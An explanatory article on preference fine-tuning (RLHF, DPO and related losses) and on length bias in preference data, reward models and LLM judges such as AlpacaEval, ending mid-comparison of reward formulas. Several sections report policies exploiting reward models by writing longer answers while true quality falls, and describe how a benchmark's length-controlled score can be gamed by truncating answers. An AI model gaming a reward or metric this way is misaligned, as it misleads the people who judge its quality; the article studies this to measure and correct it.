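# Reward functions and length bias in preference optimisation for language models

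## How preference fine-tuning works and what the KL penalty is

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes answers of the better kind more probable. Before this stage, a developer pretrains the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, then teaches it to answer questions by imitating good answers. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025; current version November 2026) places preference fine-tuning between the imitation stage and a newer one, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. He says preference fine-tuning mostly shapes style and other qualities of an answer that are hard to quantify.

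A comparison records only which of two answers is better. To train on it, a method needs a reward function, a formula or separate model that turns an answer into a number. Methods use different reward functions, and this choice affects which answers gain probability and how strongly. The trained model can pick up patterns in the reward that have little to do with quality. Length is the best-known example. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) describes models that write much longer answers after preference training without necessarily writing better ones.

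### Tokens, log probabilities and preference pairs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and the actions are its possible answers.

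Multiplying hundreds of probabilities gives extremely small numbers, so in practice people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Its probability is 0.1, and its log probability (with natural logarithms, as throughout) is −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30. A token's log probability is never positive, so adding a token never raises the total. This causes much of the trouble with length described later.

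Supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage, raises the log probability of each token in a set of good answers. The resulting model is the starting point for training the policy, and a frozen copy of it usually serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, used to measure how far the policy has drifted.

The data for the next stage are preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$. Comparisons have a practical advantage over scores. In an early application of the technique to language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found in their first trials that people struggled to give consistent numerical ratings, so they asked them to pick the best of several texts instead. Today the judge is often a machine, and according to Lambert, most of the popular data sets for methods such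 as DPO (explained below) contain answers written by various models and rated by a strong one.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Labellers disagree with one another, so a useful account of preference has to be probabilistic. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of one answer winning against another depends on the two rewards as follows:

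$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1, that answer has a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%.

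The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt therefore changes no predicted preference, and the amount can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions that differ in this way equivalent, and their method depends on this equivalence.

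The model is a simplification because a single reward per answer implies a consistent ranking, whereas real preferences can form a cycle. For example, A may beat B on accuracy, B may beat C on clarity, and C may beat A on brevity. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) adds that annotators have different tastes, and that pairwise choices alone do not reveal how many kinds of annotator there are or what each kind wants. A reward fitted to such data is a sort of compromise and need not match anyone's actual preferences.

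In the classic procedure a developer fits the hidden reward with a separate network, the reward model. This is usually a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Its training minimises, on average over the preference pairs,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is close to zero when the winner scores far above the loser and large when the order is wrong.

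### Entropy and KL divergence

Once a reward exists, the obvious next step is to push the policy towards answers that score well. Before looking at how far to push, one needs two measures. Entropy describes how widely a policy spreads its probability:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

It is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the choices become more even. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, describes how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

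$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, taken over answers that the policy produces. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Imagine a prompt with only three possible answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Entropy | KL from reference |
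|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Reordered policy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.17 |
| Narrow policy | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The KL divergence for the reordered policy is 0.1 log(0.1/0.7) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.2) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.1) = −0.19 + 0 + 1.36 = 1.17. This policy is exactly as varied as the reference model but favours a different answer. The narrow policy has lost nearly all its variety, yet its KL divergence is only about a quarter as large, so a small KL divergence does not guarantee varied output.

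This is because the average runs over the policy's own answers. An answer that the policy has almost stopped giving contributes almost nothing, however common it was in the reference model. If the narrow policy stopped giving B and C completely, its KL divergence would rise only to 0.36. The same change would raise the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, from 0.59 to infinity. The usual preference objective uses the version that averages over the policy's answers, called reverse KL. Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning amounts to minimising the opposite version, forward KL, with the training answers as the target.

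### The RLHF objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) looks for the policy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, and beta is a positive number that sets how much reward a unit of KL divergence costs.

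There are several reasons for the penalty. A reward model has seen answers of the kind that the supervised fine-tuned model writes, and its scores become unreliable further away, where a policy can collect high scores for bad text. The penalty also preserves some diversity. Ziegler and colleagues describe it as playing the role of an entropy bonus, and a little algebra shows in what sense:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

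The first term on the right favours varied answers. The second favours text to which the reference model assigns high probability, and it can outweigh the first. In some of Ziegler and colleagues' tasks, human labellers judged only the style of a text, and the penalty's second term kept the text coherent and on topic.

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible, so implementations estimate it from samples. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common scheme. At each token, training subtracts beta times the token's log probability under the policy minus its log probability under the reference model. It adds the reward model's score once, at the end of the answer. The sum of the log probability differences can be negative for a single answer, although its average over the policy's answers is at least zero.

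Researchers set beta and then measure the KL divergence that results. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let beta vary, raising it by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below.

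The objective has an exact solution, which one can reach in a few steps. Take a single prompt, since the best policy for one prompt does not depend on the others, and leave it out of the notation, so that $\pi(y)$ is short for $\pi(y \mid x)$ and $r(y)$ for $r(x,y)$. Writing the KL divergence as an average gives

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

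Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right].$$

The reward term equals $\log \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, so it can move into the denominator of the fraction, which becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. This quantity is positive, but over all answers it does not add up to 1. Call its sum

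$$Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

and divide by it. The result is a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The distribution $\pi^*$ is the reference probability times the exponential of reward over beta, normalised by $Z$. The quantity to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z$. Since $Z$ does not depend on the policy $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are equal, the best policy is $\pi^*$.

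With the reference model from the table, let answers A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let beta be 1. The products are 0.700, 0.544 and 0.739, and their sum $Z$ is 1.983. Dividing each product by $Z$ gives probabilities of 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373. Answer C has the highest reward but ends up only slightly more likely than A, because its probability under the reference model was one seventh of A's. An answer with a reference probability of zero would keep a probability of zero whatever its reward.

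For a real language model, the formula is hard to use directly because $Z$ is a sum over every text the model could write. RLHF instead approaches the optimum by trial and error, typically with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts probability towards those that scored better than expected. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that PPO also needs an additional network to estimate the expected reward, which increases memory use and computation.

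### From the solution to DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same solution in the opposite direction. Rather than computing the best policy for a known reward, it computes the reward for which a given policy would be best. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives, with the prompt still left out of the notation,

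$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The unmanageable sum is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z$ is the same for both:

$$r(y_w) - r(y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

In the three-answer example, the log ratios of the optimal policy to the reference are −0.684 for A, 0.316 for B and 1.316 for C. Each is below the true reward by 0.684, which is $\log Z$. This constant cancels when one log ratio is subtracted from another, so the differences are exactly 1, the same as between the true rewards. If the answers were to different prompts, the constants would differ and would not cancel.

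What remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and choose its parameters so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss, in which every probability is conditional on the pair's own prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

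It is the reward model's loss with one substitution. In place of a separate network's score stands the quantity

$$\hat r_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

the implicit reward. It is positive for an answer that has become more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative for one that has become less probable. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form loses no generality as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability: each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member that one can write this way.

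At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are usually identical, so all implicit rewards are zero. Each update raises the log probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(y_l) - \hat r_\theta(y_w))$. The weight starts at one half, approaches 1 for pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly by a wide margin, and approaches 0 for pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin. The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so both can rise or fall by the same amount without changing it.

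DPO contains no explicit KL term, and accounts differ on how firmly it keeps the policy close to the reference model. Lambert says that beta fixes the KL constraint and that training moves the policy towards the exact solution for that beta. Raheja and Pochhi say that the constraint holds at the optimum, but that nothing enforces it before training reaches that point. Their reading fits the loss better. A KL divergence is an average over the answers that the policy currently writes, while the DPO loss is computed only from the answers in the data set and does not directly constrain the probability of any others.

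DPO is one of the direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Others change the implicit reward. SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), for instance, drops the reference model and divides an answer's log probability by its number of tokens. Its beta only scales the reward and is unrelated to a KL penalty.

### Offline and online training

DPO and RLHF learn from different texts, although the derivation makes them look interchangeable. DPO in its original form is an offline method, which means it uses a fixed set of preference pairs that exist before training begins. PPO is an online method, in which the policy generates new answers throughout training and learns from their scores. If an online policy develops a flaw, the flaw appears in its next batch of answers, and a sound reward model can give those answers lower scores. Offline training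 lacks this correction because the answers in the data set do not change as the policy changes.

Usage of "offline" and "online" varies a little. In Ziegler and colleagues' offline data collection, people label only the original model's texts, but the policy still trains on its own samples. In their online variant, people also keep labelling the current policy's texts, so that the researchers can retrain the reward model as the policy moves away from its starting point.

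The reward formula and the source of the data are also separate choices. Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but has the current policy write new answers, which a judge sorts into winners and losers. Meng and colleagues used a halfway arrangement in one of their set-ups. They had the starting model write five answers to each prompt, paired the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest, and trained on those pairs without generating new ones. The data match the policy at first, but gradually stop matching it as training proceeds.

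## Length bias in preference data, reward models and judges

Some of the pressure towards longer answers exists before a developer chooses an implicit reward. Longer answers may win more often in the preference data, a reward model fitted to that data can exaggerate the pattern, and the judge that evaluates the trained policy may also favour length. Length bias means favouring longer answers by more than their quality warrants, and this excess is hard to measure. Longer answers are often more complete, so a win for the longer answer is not in itself a sign of bias.

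### Length gaps in preference data

In two widely used data sets of human comparisons, the winners are slightly longer than the losers. Anthropic HH contains conversations with an assistant, and Reddit TL;DR contains short summaries of Reddit posts. Park and colleagues give these lengths in tokens:

| | Mean, winners | Mean, losers | Median, winners | Median, losers | Standard deviation, winners |
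|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 79.6 | 75.7 | 57 | 51 | 74.0 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 37.9 | 35.2 | 36 | 34 | 13.9 |

The gap between mean lengths is 3.9 tokens (5%) in HH and 2.7 tokens (8%) in TL;DR. Relative to the spread of lengths, the gap is larger in TL;DR, at about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with a twentieth in HH. Both gaps are small compared with the effect of training, since Park and colleagues' DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

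*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer answer won in three other data sets. In WebGPT, where people compared long answers to questions, it won 55.7% of the time. The figure was 59.6% in Stack, which ranks technical answers by their upvotes, and 63.1% in RLCD, where a language model wrote both answers and was prompted to make one of them worse. Always picking the longer answer would therefore predict the winner a little better than chance.

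### How reward models exaggerate the gap

Reward models trained on these three data sets depended on length far more than one would expect from such figures. Singhal and colleagues trained the models from LLaMA-7B, a small open model of early 2023, and used them to score eight answers to each prompt. The average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The WebGPT reward model picked the preferred answer in only 61.5% of test pairs, about six points better than always choosing the longer answer.

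To find out why, the researchers tracked each training pair over several passes through the data and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded the loser's. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. The longer answer had usually won in pairs with a large positive difference, and the shorter answer had usually won in pairs with a large negative one, where the model was confidently wrong. Length is easy to learn, and a fairly small number of easy pairs seems to have shaped the scores. Balancing the data by length did not always remove the effect, and in RLCD the correlation fell only to 0.62.

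Singhal and colleagues then trained policies against these reward models with PPO and measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. They sorted answers by length into 20-token buckets and compared the average reward in each bucket before and after training. Gains within a bucket cannot come from much longer answers. The rest of the gain comes from a shift towards longer answers, which already had higher rewards before PPO.

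| | Longer answer wins | Correlation of length and reward | Mean tokens before PPO | Mean tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain within buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is somewhat unreliable because answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few length buckets allowed a fair comparison. In a second run, tripling the KL penalty kept answers at about 120 tokens, and the share was 15%. The Stack result is also harder to interpret, because the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow. Length still seems to have accounted for most of the reward gain in two of the three settings, at least for the one 7-billion-parameter model tested in 2023.

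### Length as the only reward

If reward models mostly measure length, a formula that measures nothing else should do nearly as well. Singhal and colleagues tried this by replacing the reward model with

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the answer and $L$ a target length, set between 120 and 250 depending on the data set. The reward is highest when the answer is exactly as long as the target and falls off on both sides. The table gives the share of comparisons that each variant won against the starting model, with its average length in tokens. The judge was a simulation of human annotators that runs on OpenAI models.

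| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward matched the learned one almost everywhere. A judge that favours longer answers is unlikely to be the full explanation, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers sampled without reward training gave longer text than the length reward did but won far less often. Training on length with a KL penalty must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty on repetition and other easy padding was too large, which left more descriptive writing as the way to reach the target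 length.

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, got a different result when they trained for longer. They trained a LLaMA-2-7B policy for up to 5,000 PPO steps, and their reward was the number of words divided by 100, with no target length. Every 500 steps they scored the policy's answers with a 34-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true quality. This score, which they call the gold reward, rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, while the length reward kept climbing.

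The two findings are compatible. Singhal and colleagues trained for at most 400 steps, as Kim and Seo point out, and used a reward that stopped growing at the target length. A policy that starts with short answers can gain from writing more, up to a point. When Kim and Seo multiplied the length reward by a penalty for repeated phrases, the later decline became much milder. When they also multiplied it by a measure of relevance to the question, the sharp drop disappeared. Rewarding relevance without length also failed. However, Kim and Seo's gold reward is itself a learned model and could have its own biases.

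### Newer reward models and overcorrection

Developers have since tried to remove length bias from their reward models, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where padding an answer does not make it more correct. For each problem they took a correct answer (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), both written by Llama 3.1 8B, and had the same model expand the correct answer to about 477 words. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

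| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, and its 83.7% score comes from favouring the longer text. The four newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias. A reward model should not score a padded correct answer below a wrong one, though some penalty for tripling the length of a simple solution is reasonable, and a small model's padding may also be clumsy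 in other ways.

The same researchers also measured the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench2, a benchmark that mixes chat, reasoning and safety prompts. It was 0.61 for DeBERTa and still positive for newer models, for example 0.37 for AllenAI's and 0.27 for Skywork Llama 8B. These figures pool answers to different prompts, so part of the correlation may arise because some kinds of prompt get both longer answers and higher scores. When they compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation had an average magnitude of only 0.10 across the five models. Singhal and colleagues had found 0.55 to 0.72 with a similar measure, although on other prompts. Length bias in reward models seems to have become much weaker since 2023, and one can no longer assume that it favours longer answers.

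### Judges

Developers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that reads two answers and picks the better one, to check whether training helped. AlpacaEval, a common benchmark that uses such a judge, has 805 instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each of a model's answers with a baseline answer, also by GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. The baseline scores 50% against itself by construction. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a simple change of prompt can shift the win rate. The baseline model's win rate fell to 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

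A judge could favour long answers for their sheer length or for what they contain. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that the quality a judge perceives is a sum of two parts:

$$\text{quality} \propto \text{desirability} + \text{information mass}$$

Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the instruction, which Hu and colleagues measure as conditional entropy. It tends to grow with the number of words.

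They tested the idea by changing one part at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as both writer and judge. To lengthen an answer without adding information, they pasted the same text three times, and its win rate against the normal answer fell below 50%. Biased, illogical or toxic answers with about the normal amount of information lost heavily. When they varied the detail without changing desirability, concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons with the normal ones, and detailed answers won 65.8%. Answers to a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic won 70.2%.

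The formula is a loose assumption, since it adds a probability of acceptance to an entropy and the two have no common unit. The experiments support the narrower claim that this judge rewarded added content but not repetition. Rewarding added content can still lead to bad verdicts when the question does not call for more. In one case, GPT-4 wrote well over 500 words on whether a tweet was offensive, and the judge preferred this answer to a much shorter one that people liked better.

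### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues try to estimate what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, it predicts the probability of a win as

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi \,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

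The first term is the overall difference in strength between the two models. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\phi$ is the effect of length on the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so an extra hundred words matter less when the gap is already wide. The third term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction, which can affect the two models differently.

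After fitting the regression, one sets the length term to zero, computes the probability of a win for each instruction and averages the results. Suppose that for some instruction the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, $\phi$ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.21), or 55%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the model's apparent lead on this instruction would be due to length.

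The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. The baseline model's score ranged from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the verbose one, compared with 22.9% to 64.3% for the raw win rate. Many proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers, moved up the leaderboard, and several open models with preference training moved down. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

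The method does not correct a judge's other biases, such as a preference for lists or for its own writing, although one could add terms for them. A developer can also manipulate the score by cutting most answers down to a few characters and leaving only the best ones whole, because the regression then attributes the losses to length. In a test with GPT-4's answers, this trick raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues therefore penalise large values of $\phi$, which brought the score down to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

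A deeper limitation is that the regression cannot separate useful length from padding. If a model writes more on exactly those instructions where more is helpful, part of its real advantage ends up in the length term and disappears with it. Hu and colleagues' study with human judges suggests that this matters. The table shows how often GPT-4's answers under three prompts beat its normal answers, according to people and to the two versions of the benchmark:

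| Prompt | Human judges | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rate is closer to the human figure than the length-controlled rate is in every row. People disliked the concise answers even more than the judge did, so it is hard to argue that this judge overvalued length compared with them. Hu and colleagues take the result as evidence against the length-controlled rate, but that rate estimates a different quantity. People compared the answers as written, while the regression predicts verdicts on hypothetical answers of equal length. The length-controlled rate can rank a varied set of models well, as the Chatbot Arena result suggests, and still wrongly estimate the effect of asking one model for more detail.

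Hu and colleagues prefer to match lengths in advance. They had GPT-4 write baseline answers in five length ranges up to 1,000 words, and they compare each model answer with a baseline from the same range. With this method, human and machine win rates agreed to within about one percentage point for all three prompts. The gain from adding DPO to a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model was 7.0 points, compared with 8.3 on ordinary AlpacaEval, so by this estimate length accounted for 1.3 points of the measured improvement.

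### When length is part of quality

The human verdicts in the table support a more general reply to work on length bias, that people often want longer answers for good reasons. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the right length depends on the question. A request to explain something in simple terms calls for some length, whereas someone who asks what makes garlic taste hot probably wants a direct answer. Kim and Seo reached a similar view from their experiments. Their most reliable reward favoured length only for open-ended questions, and favoured agreement with a reference answer for factual ones.

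If this is right, treating all questions alike should make a reward model less accurate. Bu and colleagues tested two existing corrections on WebGPT, one that balances the training data by length and another that trains a separate output to absorb the effect of length. Both lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.51 to slightly below zero, but accuracy on test pairs fell from 62.2% to 59.1% with the first and 57.9% with the second. On questions they classed as length-sensitive, the error rate rose from 19% to about 45%, while on the others it fell from 64% to less than 40%. The sizes of these last two shifts need some caution, because the researchers sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of winner and loser, so any correction for length will help one group and hurt the other. The loss in overall accuracy does not have this problem, but it could partly reflect annotators'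 own bias towards length, since the test labels come from the same source as the training labels.

Dubois and colleagues report that AlpacaEval's designers initially chose not to control for length, because people showed similar preferences about length in the data they had analysed. This became a problem when developers used the benchmark as a leaderboard and models could gain from length in ways that human readers would probably not have rewarded. Length can be a fair sign of quality in answers that haven't been optimised for it, but a poor one after a policy has trained against a reward or judge that responds to it. Kim and Seo's gold reward, which first rose and then fell, fits this account.

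### How verbose deployed chatbots are

Reward models and judges matter here only because they affect what users read. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured unnecessary length in chatbot answers with YapBench, which has 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. The prompts are empty or ambiguous messages that call for a brief request to clarify, factual questions such as who wrote *1984*, and requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, they wrote a minimal sufficient answer and counted how many more characters a model's answer had. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in the three categories.

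Across 76 models available by the end of 2025, the score ranged from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. GPT-5.2 scored 87, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 97 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 540. Many models were terse with one type of prompt and long-winded with another. GPT-5 typically added 8.5 characters to a factual answer but 272.5 to its reply to an ambiguous message. When asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek V3.2 named Alexander Fleming and then went on to discuss wartime mass production and the 1945 Nobel Prize.

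Newer models were slightly more verbose on average, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21, so date accounts for about 4% of the variation. The benchmark covers only prompts where brevity is best, and the models were tested without the system prompts that a chatbot's developer would normally add. It also compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it does not measure how much of the excess comes from preference training. The wide spread among models of similar age does suggest that verbosity depends a good deal on developers' choices.

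## Reward formulas based on summed and averaged log probability

Apart from any bias in the data or the judge, length affects a direct alignment algorithm through its implicit reward formula. An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so long answers usually have much lower totals than short ones. A reward formula can use this total unchanged, compare it with the reference model's total, or divide it by the number of tokens.

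### The formulas side by side

The table shows how nine methods score an answer $y$, omitting the prompt from the notation. Meng and colleagues list the losses of the first eight. The ninth is length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO), which the developers of several recent models have adopted.

| Method | Score of an answer | Treatment of length | How the loss uses the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ | Sum | Hinge loss, plus imitation term |
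| CPO | $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ | Sum | Logistic loss, plus imitation term |
| DPO | $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ | Sum, relative to reference | Logistic loss |
| IPO | $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ | Sum, relative to reference | Squared distance of the gap from a fixed target |
| KTO | $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ | Sum, relative to reference | Compares each answer with a baseline, so it needs no pairs |
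| RRHF | $\frac{1}{\lvert y \rvert} \log \pi_\theta(y)$ | Average | Hinge loss, plus imitation term |
| ORPO | $\log \frac{\bar p(y)}{1 - \bar p(y)}$ | Average | Logistic loss, plus imitation term |
| SimPO | $\frac{\beta}{\lvert y \rvert} \log \pi_\theta(y)$ | Average | Logistic loss with a target margin |
| LN-DPO | $\frac{\beta}{\lvert y \rvert} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ | Average, relative to reference | Logistic loss |

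The logistic loss applies DPO's $-\log \sigma(\cdot)$ to the gap between the winner's score and the loser's. A hinge loss falls to zero once the gap reaches a set size. The imitation term raises the winner's log probability directly, as supervised fine-tuning does. In ORPO, $\bar p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $\exp\big(\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y)\big)$, or loosely the probability of a typical token.

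### One preference pair under each formula

Suppose the winner has 100 tokens with an average log probability of −1.0 under the policy, and the loser has 50 tokens with an average of −1.2. A typical token then has a probability of 0.37 in the winner and 0.30 in the loser. Under the reference model, the averages are −1.1 for the winner and −1.15 for the loser.

| | Winner | Loser | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
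| Summed log probability | −100 | −60 | −40 |
| Summed log ratio to the reference | 10 | −2.5 | 12.5 |
| Average log probability | −1.0 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| Average log ratio to the reference | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

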